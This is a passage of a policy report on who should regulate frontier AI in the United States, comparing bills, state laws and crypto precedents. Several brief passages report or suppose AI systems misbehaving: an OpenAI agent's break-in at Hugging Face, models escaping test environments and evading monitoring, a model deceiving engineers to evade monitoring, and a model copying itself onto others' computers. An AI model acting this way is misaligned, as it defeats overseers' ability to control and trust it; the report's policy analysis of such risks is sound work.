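President Trump's executive order of June 2 did not fill the gap. According to Mills, it set up voluntary national security assessments for frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The order's binding part requires CISA to issue directives on protecting the federal government's own computers, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that it replaced a Biden-era directive built around civil rights and privacy safeguards. The memorandum also concerns the government's own use of AI.

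The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face tested these arrangements in July. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI announced five days later that its agent had done it. OpenAI had no duty to report the escape to a federal AI regulator because none existed, and that was a bigger problem than two agencies with competing claims would have been.

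A coalition of advocacy groups made a similar complaint to Senate leaders in a September 16 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups argued that AI companies decide how far their own commitments to openness go, and that the government should set binding standards. They want strict regulation and chose examples that support it, but they are right that the commitments are voluntary.

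### Three designs from one sponsor

Representative Obernolte backed three designs for a federal AI office within seven weeks. On June 4, he and Representative Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have built on CAISI. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved his bill to put the federal AI standards office into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. On July 23, he and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong.

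The comparison below draws on the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the June 16 text of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | Great American AI Act draft | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
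| Office | CAISI | A center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement and standards agency | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who chooses its head | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, through an existing under secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Power over developers | Licenses their outside auditors and receives audits and incident reports | None | Sets minimum safety rules, licenses outside verifiers and receives incident reports |
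| Money authorized | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | None, except fees to cover registration |
| Special pay for technical experts | Yes | For up to 15 people | No |

An authorization only permits Congress to provide the money, which takes another vote. Even the largest figure is about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day. Still, it would be a great improvement on the $10 million or less that Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

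The FRONTIER Act assigns the most work and authorizes the least money. It creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. Within 180 days of enactment, the new official would have to issue three sets of rules, each after public notice and comment, on developers' safety plans, on licensing verifiers, and on what counts as a significant change to a model or a plan. The SEC and the CFTC, which already had thousands of employees between them, were about a year late with their joint swap definitions. An office that starts with no staff is unlikely to do better. It would have to pay for writing the rules and reviewing incident reports with whatever money the Commerce Department could spare.

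The Commerce Secretary could appoint this official without a Senate vote. The Constitution allows that for officials who work under a department head, but Commerce's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. Trahan's November revision would instead create an Office of AI Security under a Senate-confirmed official. Senators could question the nominee in public about finances, industry ties and plans. But confirmation often takes months, so Congress should let an acting head start work on the rules.

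The Science Committee's bill would instead have a center test models under voluntary agreements, and it denies the center "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The center would close after five years unless Congress renewed it. Neither the federal government nor a state could use what a developer shares with the center to regulate the developer's related activities.

Aviation offers a good argument for that last restriction. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally may not use the reports to punish them. The program therefore learns about near misses that pilots would otherwise hide. A developer might likewise give the center better access if it did not fear a fine.

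But the restriction fits badly with the FRONTIER Act. Suppose Congress passed both bills, and the center found that a model could help an amateur make a deadly virus. The Commerce Secretary would want to use that result to stop the model's release, but the developer could argue that the center's statute forbade that use. NASA's program does not stop the FAA from grounding an unsafe plane. Congress could follow that example by protecting what a developer volunteers about its past mistakes while letting regulators act on dangers the center discovers.

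### Proposals for other agencies

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would assign frontier AI to the Energy Department. Their September 2025 bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in the department's testing program before release or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. In 2023, they had proposed a new independent body to license AI.

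The Energy Department has obvious advantages in weapons expertise and computing, and CAISI would need help with both. The department's laboratories employ scientists who design nuclear weapons and hold the necessary security clearances, so they can judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is dangerous. The laboratories also have some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

The main objection to choosing the Energy Department is a conflict of interest. In November 2025 Trump told the department to build a national AI platform for scientific research with private companies as partners, so it would be regulating companies it relied on. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. The objection also applies to the Commerce Department,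 which runs a program to promote exports of American AI.

Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7 that would give NIST a larger role. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable safety standards with other agencies, and a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met them. The standards would cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself. Open-source models would have special standards.

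This would put people with expertise in measurement in charge of writing standards. But NIST has little experience of enforcement, and companies usually cooperate with it because it isn't their regulator. If Congress adopted the framework, it would need to name another body to investigate violations and impose penalties, or accept that giving NIST those powers would change the kind of agency it is.

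Other proposals were at an earlier stage. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press. In November, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of another House bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline leaves the hardest drafting for later, including the provisions on which official can give which order.

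The most ambitious proposal is a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar included in their bill to ban superintelligence. A department would have a seat in the Cabinet and no older mission competing with AI, but it would take years to build. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it combined all or part of 22 agencies, and federal auditors kept the merger on their list of high-risk programs for at least a decade. If a new department took even three years to organize, several generations of frontier models would be released before it was ready.

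### The White House accord and task force

The president can act faster than Congress if the companies agree. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

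If the companies keep to these dates, each will have an outside auditor three months after signing, sooner than any agency could have finished a rule. But they must hire the auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could start by auditing a company against its own policies, but weak policies would be easier to pass.

The accord also depends entirely on the companies' reasons to keep it. They want government contracts and export licenses and would like to avoid a stricter law, so they may well comply. But the accord creates no fines of its own and does not bind a developer that never signed. The next president could also drop it. Biden's order requiring developers to report on large training runs lasted less than 15 months.

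On October 4, Trump announced a task force to run the administration's AI policy (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC when it sued Ripple. He can combine the spy agencies' information, much of it classified, about foreign theft of models and attacks that use AI. But his intelligence post gives him no authority to regulate a private American company, and a president cannot give him that authority by naming him to a task force.

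An intelligence chief is also a poor choice for a permanent regulator. Developers need published rules, and the public needs to know whether developers follow them, but intelligence agencies work in secret for good reasons. Americans would worry, with some justification, about spy agencies having regular access to systems that hold millions of people's private conversations.

Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, addressed their October letter to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. The senators wanted CAISI to have enough money and expertise, and wanted the Energy Department's laboratories to be able to test models independently. They did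 not ask the task force to do the testing itself.

### A stolen model and a hospital

A hypothetical case shows which of these bodies could act, and when. In March, thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from an American developer's servers. In June, a criminal gang uses the copy to break into an Ohio hospital's network and lock its records. Ambulances have to go to other hospitals, and four patients die.

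Under the law as of December 2026, the developer would have no general duty to tell a federal AI office about the theft in March. If its shares traded publicly, it would have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the theft was material. It would probably call the FBI, which could investigate the hacking and the theft of trade secrets. CAISI might know what the model could do, if the developer had let it run tests. CISA could warn hospitals to prepare, but only if someone had told it that the weights had been stolen.

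Many more agencies could act in June. The Department of Health and Human Services could investigate whether the hospital had protected its patients' records, and fine it if it had not. CISA could help restore the network, and the Treasury could freeze the gang's assets if investigators identified it. The FTC could sue the developer if it had exaggerated its security. None of them could simply order the developer to secure its servers before it finished training its next model. Unlike the hospital that was attacked, the developer would have no federal regulator with detailed security rules.

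The July text of the FRONTIER Act would change how a theft like the one in March is handled, provided the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The developer would have to report the theft to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, even if nobody had yet been hurt. If the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Its published safety plan would have to cover the protection of model weights, and if it had ignored that plan, the attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For the very largest developers, the Under Secretary could order an immediate outside assessment.

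But the bill does not require the Under Secretary to pass the warning on. It requires the office to limit incident reports to staff with a "specific need to know" and does not mention CISA or the health department. The federal agency that warns hospitals might not learn of the theft, even though state attorneys general who signed up for the reports would. Congress could fix this with one sentence requiring the office to alert CISA at once about stolen weights.

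The bill's strongest power would not help much either. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident or causing over $1 billion in property damage. An attack on one hospital might not meet that threshold. A suspension would also bind only the developer, its affiliates and people working with them, so it would not apply to the gang's copy.

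The wording may also leave a gap. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a catastrophic risk as one that can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the section on emergency orders mentions only development, deployment and internal use. A developer with badly guarded servers could argue that the danger came from how it stored the model, so the Secretary had no power to act. The Secretary would have a good reply if the developer was still using or selling the model. But a retired model can be just as useful to thieves, so Congress should add "storage" to the section on emergency orders.

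### Staff, money and independence

Clearly assigning authority to an agency does little good if the agency cannot carry it out. In 2024 the CFTC, which might have to oversee crypto exchanges with millions of customers, had only about 700 employees, while the SEC had about 5,000.

Frontier AI has fewer companies to watch than crypto does, so an office with 200 good engineers and investigators might be enough, if it could hire them. CAISI has had trouble keeping senior people, and both Chris Fall and the safety researcher Paul Christiano had left by late July 2026. The Science Committee's bill would let its center pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, which is under $300,000. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that. Some people will take a public job for less, but an office that can make only 15 such offers would lose much of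 its expertise if five of those experts left.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce the need for government engineers by relying on private verifiers. Each of the largest developers would hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety work at least twice a year. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, verifiers would see unredacted material and have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. But developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier might lose business to a lenient one.

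The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, and it would let the Under Secretary revoke the license of a verifier whose methods failed. That works only if the office has people who can recognize bad methods. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators later faulted the FAA's oversight. An AI office would need to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself, without telling them in advance which ones.

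Independence from the president is harder to secure. The CFTC has five seats, and no more than three members may come from one party. When all the seats are filled, a decision normally needs support from several members. But all five commissioners serving at the start of 2025 left that year, and the president filled only the chairman's seat. A commission protects against control by one person only if the president nominates members and the Senate confirms them.

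Legal protection against dismissal has also weakened. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from firing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without accusing them of misconduct, despite a 1935 precedent that had protected them from such firings. The Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered her case. Congress therefore can't count on a ban on political firings to protect an AI regulator. The Commerce Secretary, who would issue the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, has no such protection.

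A president could abuse that power in two ways. One is to press the Secretary to suspend the model of a company whose leaders had criticized him. The bill guards against this fairly well. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, and a first order would expire within 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer would get a decision within 30 days. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days of its issue, and a court could review a final order.

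A president could also tell the Secretary to leave a friendly company alone, and the bill offers much less protection against that. If a verifier referred an imminent danger, the Secretary would only have to consider it. Nobody could appeal a decision to do nothing or find out the reasons for it. Congress could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within a week and send the answer to the relevant committees, with a secret annex if necessary. A reluctant Secretary could still decline to act, but would leave a written record that could end their career if an accident followed.

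### One lead agency or several

The strongest argument for a single lead agency is that it could act quickly in an emergency. If a model is copying itself onto other companies' computers, someone has to decide within hours whether to order its developer to shut it down. Two agencies with equal power could wait for each other or issue conflicting orders. Having one agency in charge also tells developers where to send reports, and lets voters and Congress know whom to hold responsible.

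The FRONTIER Act takes this idea a long way. Its emergency section would be the only means by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could challenge any other order in court. If the report about Anthropic's export letter is right, the clause might prevent a similar letter based on such a risk. It would also reduce the chance of a dispute like the one over BUSD. But if the Secretary refused to act, the Defense Department could not restrict the model because of that risk, even if its own tests had found the danger.

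The best case for shared oversight is that no single office has all the necessary knowledge. Judging whether a model can help someone make a nuclear weapon takes different experts and security clearances from judging whether it can help with a virus or a cyberattack. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies work together on a common scale of AI hazards. Each level would have required safeguards, just as laboratories must take more precautions with Ebola than with a cold virus. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already do in banks and nuclear plants.

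A common scale is a good idea and would give developers clearer instructions than a general duty to manage catastrophic risk. The paper's six-month deadline for this large group to publish the levels is less convincing, since joint rules by just two agencies have taken far longer. Somebody would also have to settle disputes between agencies, such as when one wants strict limits on a model that another wants to use.

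Congress can reconcile these two cases by dividing the work by task. One lead agency should write the rules, receive the reports and issue orders. The Energy Department, the health agencies and the security agencies should test for the hazards they understand, and should have the legal right to examine a model and send their findings to the lead agency. Congress should also require the lead agency to consult them, so that it has to answer their warnings.

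The Commerce Department is probably the most practical lead agency for now, because it already houses CAISI, which could start work while Congress considers something more independent. An office there would need a Senate-confirmed head and its own budget, and should have no part in promoting AI exports. Fees on the largest developers could supply much of the money. If four companies each paid $25 million a year, they would cover the $100 million that Obernolte's first draft authorized. The statute should set the fee by formula, so that neither a company nor the Secretary could use it to bargain over a safety decision.

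## Dividing authority between Washington and the states

Any federal agency that takes charge of frontier AI will have to deal with state law from the start. California already regulates frontier developers, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Congress has to decide which state-law duties to keep. It has not made that decision for crypto exchanges, which answered to state officials throughout the dispute between the SEC and the CFTC.

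### State licenses for crypto companies

States have long licensed money transmitters, businesses such as Western Union that move other people's money. Every state except Montana requires a license, though states disagree about when the requirement covers crypto. An applicant usually must post a bond, show it has enough capital, put its owners through background checks and accept regular examinations. An exchange that wanted customers across the country therefore needed dozens of approvals, whereas LedgerX could offer its derivatives nationwide under the CFTC's supervision. State regulators have reduced the repetition with a shared application system and some joint examinations, but each still decides separately on each company.

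New York introduced a crypto license, the BitLicense, in June 2015. A company needs approval from the state's Department of Financial Services before it serves New Yorkers, and again before it makes a major change to its product. The exchange Bitstamp estimated that applying cost it about $100,000. Kraken and several other companies left the state that August instead of applying, and Coinbase did not get its license until January 2017. As a result, New Yorkers had fewer exchanges to choose from, but they also couldn't use FTX US, which filed for bankruptcy in November 2022.

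State officials also caught problems that federal agencies missed or were slow to act on. In April 2019 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, took the exchange Bitfinex to court, along with its affiliate Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin. Bitfinex had lost access to about $850 million and had drawn on Tether's reserves to cover the shortfall, while Tether assured customers that its coins were fully backed. The companies settled for $18.5 million in February 2021. The CFTC had subpoenaed both companies in 2017 but did not fine Tether until eight months after the settlement.

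In September 2021, officials in New Jersey, Texas and Alabama acted against Celsius, a company that paid interest on customers' crypto, for offering unregistered securities. Celsius froze withdrawals in June 2022 and went bankrupt the next month, owing customers about $4.7 billion. The SEC sued a year later. The three states had spotted the danger early, but they could protect only their own residents, and Celsius went on taking deposits elsewhere.

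In July 2026, James described to senators how the Clarity Act would restrict state and local law enforcement, according to *CFTC Proposes Conflicts Rules for Affiliated Registrants* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026). She was defending her own office's power, but the Tether case gives her a good argument.

### Prediction markets and the word "exclusive"

Even if Congress gave a federal agency "exclusive" authority, such overlap might remain. On paper, the CFTC already has exclusive authority over futures and swaps that trade on the exchanges it regulates, but prediction markets have shown that the word leaves much unsettled.

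On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay a fixed amount, usually $1, if something happens. If a contract on a football team's victory costs 60 cents, buyers are giving the team roughly a 60 percent chance of winning. Companies such as Kalshi list these contracts on exchanges registered with the CFTC. Many state officials consider the sports contracts ordinary betting, which requires a state gambling license and is illegal in some states.

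The CFTC and the exchanges argue that the contracts are swaps. The Commodity Exchange Act defines swaps to include contracts with a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A championship game can affect the income of a team, a broadcaster or a city's hotels. They say that if the contracts are swaps, fifty states cannot each decide whether a national exchange may list them.

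The states reply that this reading is too broad because it would make almost any sports bet a swap. Congress would then have taken over sports betting when it rewrote the derivatives laws in 2010, and nobody noticed at the time. The states also point out that the act preserves their authority outside the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, and that Congress expressly displaced state gambling laws for certain other contracts in another section, as it could have done for these.

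Judges have found both arguments persuasive. Andrew Gordon, a federal judge in Nevada, accepted each in turn, shielding Kalshi from state enforcement in April 2025 and withdrawing the protection that November. Rulings in summer 2026 were just as divided.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | State court, Washington | Preliminary injunction against an exchange, which then agreed to block users in the state |
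| July 27 | Federal court, Minnesota | Blocked a new state ban on sports, election and some other contracts |
| July 29 | Federal court, eastern Wisconsin | Refused the CFTC's request to stop the state from applying its gambling law to sports contracts |
| August 4 | Federal court, Utah | Ruled that the Commodity Exchange Act does not displace Utah's gambling laws |

The Utah decision was a final ruling on the merits, and the exchange appealed to the Tenth Circuit (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026, *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed*). The Sixth Circuit heard arguments on July 30 in two more cases, one that Ohio had won and one that Tennessee had lost. As of August 10, neither court had ruled. Meanwhile, companies had to follow different rules in each state. One agreed to keep Nevadans off its platform or pay $120,000 a day, while another launched sports contracts nationwide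 and sued New York officials the next day.

A grant of exclusive authority establishes who regulates a subject, but not which matters fall under that subject. A federal AI law that gave the Commerce Department exclusive authority over "frontier AI safety" would invite the same lawsuits, because a state could say that its law concerned consumer protection or insurance. Congress would do better to list the duties it is displacing and the kinds of state law that survive.

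### One developer under three state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as versions of one template. A developer that earns $6 billion a year and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would count as a large frontier developer in all three states.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
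|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Reports incidents to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from January 2028 |
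| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

In the framework, the developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it checks before release, how it guards the model's weights and how it would respond to an incident. The developer also publishes a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. One set of documents could probably serve all three states. In Illinois, the developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California has a similar requirement.

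Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, the developer's engineers learn that a model has been deceiving them to get around the company's monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer must report this to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by March 21. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable law enforcement or public safety authority within 24 hours.

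By then the Illinois audit rules will also be in force. An outside auditor will check each year whether the developer has complied, and the developer must keep the auditor's report for as long as it keeps the model in use, plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Most of these state duties repeat one another, and none of them conflict, because a company can obey each one without breaking another. A developer that reports to everyone within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, and one that hires an auditor for Illinois breaks no rule in New York. The extra work is filling out several forms and tracking small differences between definitions, which is a minor burden for a company with $6 billion in revenue. The crypto licenses were a bigger burden, because an exchange had to wait for a state's permission before it could serve anyone there.

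State laws could still conflict directly. If California ordered a developer to keep detailed logs of users' conversations for investigators, and another state ordered it to delete them after 30 days to protect privacy, the developer could not run the same product in both states. California's proposal for baseline standards covering every AI company makes such conflicts more likely, since other states may choose different standards.

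The three states already offer one way to avoid duplication. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a developer can comply with each law by following a substantially equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it requires outside audits at least as rigorous as those Illinois requires. Congress could therefore achieve a good deal of uniformity without preemption by passing a law strong enough for the states to accept, though each state would still decide whether the law qualified.

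### The executive order and the June draft

President Trump tried to restrain the states before Congress had written any such law. His order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. It also threatened some states' federal broadband money. The administration would draft legislation to override state laws that conflicted with its policy, except those on child safety, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens".

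An executive order alone cannot displace a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. No federal statute regulates frontier models, and the constitutional argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs even though most of the pigs came from other states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the week after Trump's order, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 the following spring.

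The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have gone much further than the order. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. States would have kept their general laws and their laws on what happens once a model is deployed.

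A model's release date is a poor dividing line between federal and state authority over AI safety. Under the draft, Illinois could not have required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but it could have required a report if the model later escaped. The draft also left unclear when a model used only by the developer's own staff counted as deployed. Because the ban covered every AI model, a state could not have required even the maker of a small hiring program to check it for racial bias before selling it.

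Careful readers disagreed about whether the draft would override state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override the California and Illinois laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three frontier laws. The text supports DLA Piper's reading, at least for duties that apply before release. The draft would also have given developers 15 days to report most incidents to the federal government, compared with the three days New York and Illinois allow.

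### The FRONTIER Act and a federal floor

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. The lawsuits that state attorneys general have filed against OpenAI under consumer law could probably continue. The change won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. But the clause has no expiration date, while the one in the draft would have expired after three years.

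In November, Trahan released an updated bill that Hashim and colleagues describe as adding a federal floor. Under a floor, states can add to the federal duties, so a developer would follow the federal rule everywhere and a stricter rule in any state that had passed one. The last column below shows how a floor would normally affect each state duty.

| State duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text | Federal floor |
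|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Mostly displaced | Displaced | Stays if at least as strict |
| Report on a new model | Unclear | Displaced | Stays if at least as strict |
| Incident reports after release | Probably stay | Displaced | Stay if at least as strict |
| Illinois audits | Partly displaced | Displaced | Stay |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably stays | Probably stays | Stays |

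The FRONTIER Act column assumes that the clause does what its sponsors want. Rep. Trahan's office wrote that the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but the bill bars only "new" obligations and does not specify what counts as new. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, summarizes the clause as stopping states from passing new laws, which would leave the three existing laws in place. A judge might instead decide that "new" means anything beyond what the federal act requires. The sponsors' summary would be some evidence of what they meant, but it is not part of the law. Congress could prevent years of litigation by naming the three statutes in the bill.

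The clause also covers more models than the federal duties do. Its headings refer to "frontier AI", but its text applies to "an AI model" and to anyone who builds one. The federal duties apply only to developers that have crossed the 10^26 threshold. If California lowered its own threshold to 10^25 to cover efficient new models, a court could find that the clause forbids the new obligations. Only Congress could then require a safety framework from a company whose models all fell below the federal threshold, because the Commerce Department could only raise that threshold.

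The July bill is better than state law in some respects. In California, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any such theft. It would also require yearly compliance audits in every state, not only in Illinois.

State attorneys general who signed up could receive incident reports and sue developers for federal penalties. But they could not sue over a violation while the US attorney general had a case pending on it, and a later federal case would pause theirs. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore file first and settle cheaply. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a judge to hear the states' objections before approving a settlement.

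### Losing state law before federal law works

The most serious problem with the July text is that its ban on state obligations would apply as soon as the bill became law, while most of the federal duties would begin later.

If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California and New York would immediately lose the power to enforce their safety frameworks, assuming the clause covers existing laws. The Commerce Department would have until August 28 to issue its first rules and set up a system for incident reports. Large developers would not need a federal framework until March 1, 2028. The very largest would also have to hire a verifier within a year after the department licensed the first one able to take them on.

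For up to six months, then, a developer that lost control of a model might not have to tell anyone unless people were in imminent danger. Developers would still have to publish a report on each new frontier model, and most would probably keep their existing frameworks. But nobody could penalize a company for ignoring its framework during the year in between. If the new office missed its deadlines, as the SEC and the CFTC did with their joint swap definitions, the gap in incident reporting would last longer.

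A court could also strike down part of the federal law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that companies might challenge the transparency duties, probably as forced speech under the First Amendment, and that nothing in the bill ties the preemption clause to those duties. If a court threw out the duties and kept the clause, no government could require the reports. The paper suggests that one sentence would fix this.

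### Uniform rules or state experiments

Supporters of preemption have a good basic argument. A developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so it cannot easily build a separate version for Illinois. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough", as quoted by DLA Piper. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Supporters can also argue on democratic grounds that if every developer follows California's rules to keep its California customers, people in Ohio live under a law their own representatives never voted on.

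The burden of the patchwork is easy to overstate, though, because only three states have passed comprehensive frontier laws, and they deliberately copied one another. The burden would grow if thirty states each added their own audit or list of forbidden abilities. Crypto exchanges faced something close to that, and it helped large companies that could afford compliance departments.

Opponents of preemption point out that states have acted while Congress has not. California had a frontier law in force before either of Obernolte and Trahan's bills existed. States can also test ideas on a smaller scale. Illinois will find out whether enough qualified auditors exist, and DLA Piper notes that Virginia has told officials to study independent verification before requiring it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft replaced "a state floor with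 a federal ceiling". The objection still applies to the July bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also calls that bill's preemption clause controversial and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

These arguments support limiting state authority over some duties more than others. Fifty separate incident forms would add little safety, so Congress should require a single federal report that is shared with the states automatically, and bar states from demanding their own versions. Audits and safety standards are still new, and nobody knows which approach works best, so states should be free to require more than the federal minimum. If two states imposed duties that a developer could not obey at the same time, the lead agency could settle the conflict by rule. The GENIUS Act is a precedent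 for this division because it lets states supervise smaller stablecoin issuers under rules similar to the federal ones.

Developers would probably want more preemption than that in exchange for supporting a bill, and Congress may have to agree to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Even then, each state duty should end only when the matching federal duty is in force and the agency is ready to enforce it. A developer would lose very little by following California's rules for another year. If a court later struck down the federal duty, the state duty should return automatically.

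## How the European Union assigned authority over crypto and AI

The European Union (EU) has also had to divide authority between a central government and its members, and it has already written statutes for both crypto and AI. For crypto, it defined token categories fairly clearly but left supervision to authorities in 27 countries. For general-purpose AI models, it chose a single supervisor.

### MiCA's categories and the EU-wide license

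The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) classifies a token mainly by what its value is tied to. That changes much less often than the founders' role, which is a major factor under *Howey*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in September 2020. The stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024 and the rest on December 30, 2024.

| Type of token | Main duty of the company behind it | Supervisor |
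|---|---|---|
| E-money token, tied to one official currency | Be a bank or licensed e-money company, and redeem the token at face value | National authority, with the European Banking Authority involved for the largest |
| Asset-referenced token, tied to something else, such as gold or several currencies | Get authorization and hold reserves | National authority, or the European Banking Authority for the largest |
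| Other crypto-assets | Publish a white paper with required contents | National authority |
| Token that is a security under older EU law | Follow securities law instead of MiCA | National securities regulator |

These categories would have settled several of the American disputes. BUSD would have been an e-money token from the start. MiCA also bars issuers and exchanges from paying interest on such tokens, which rules out the exchange rewards that helped stall the Clarity Act. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody has to publish a white paper for creating it, but an exchange that sells it still needs a license and must keep customers' tokens separate from its own. American law had no such rule for the spot market.

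The boundary between MiCA and securities law is less clear. Each member state has written the EU's definition of a security into its own law, with some differences, so a token that paid its holders a share of profits could be a security in one country and fall under MiCA in another. Stablecoins have a similar problem, because transferring a customer's e-money tokens can count as a payment service and require a second license. In June 2025 the European Banking Authority advised national regulators to wait until March 2026 before insisting on one.

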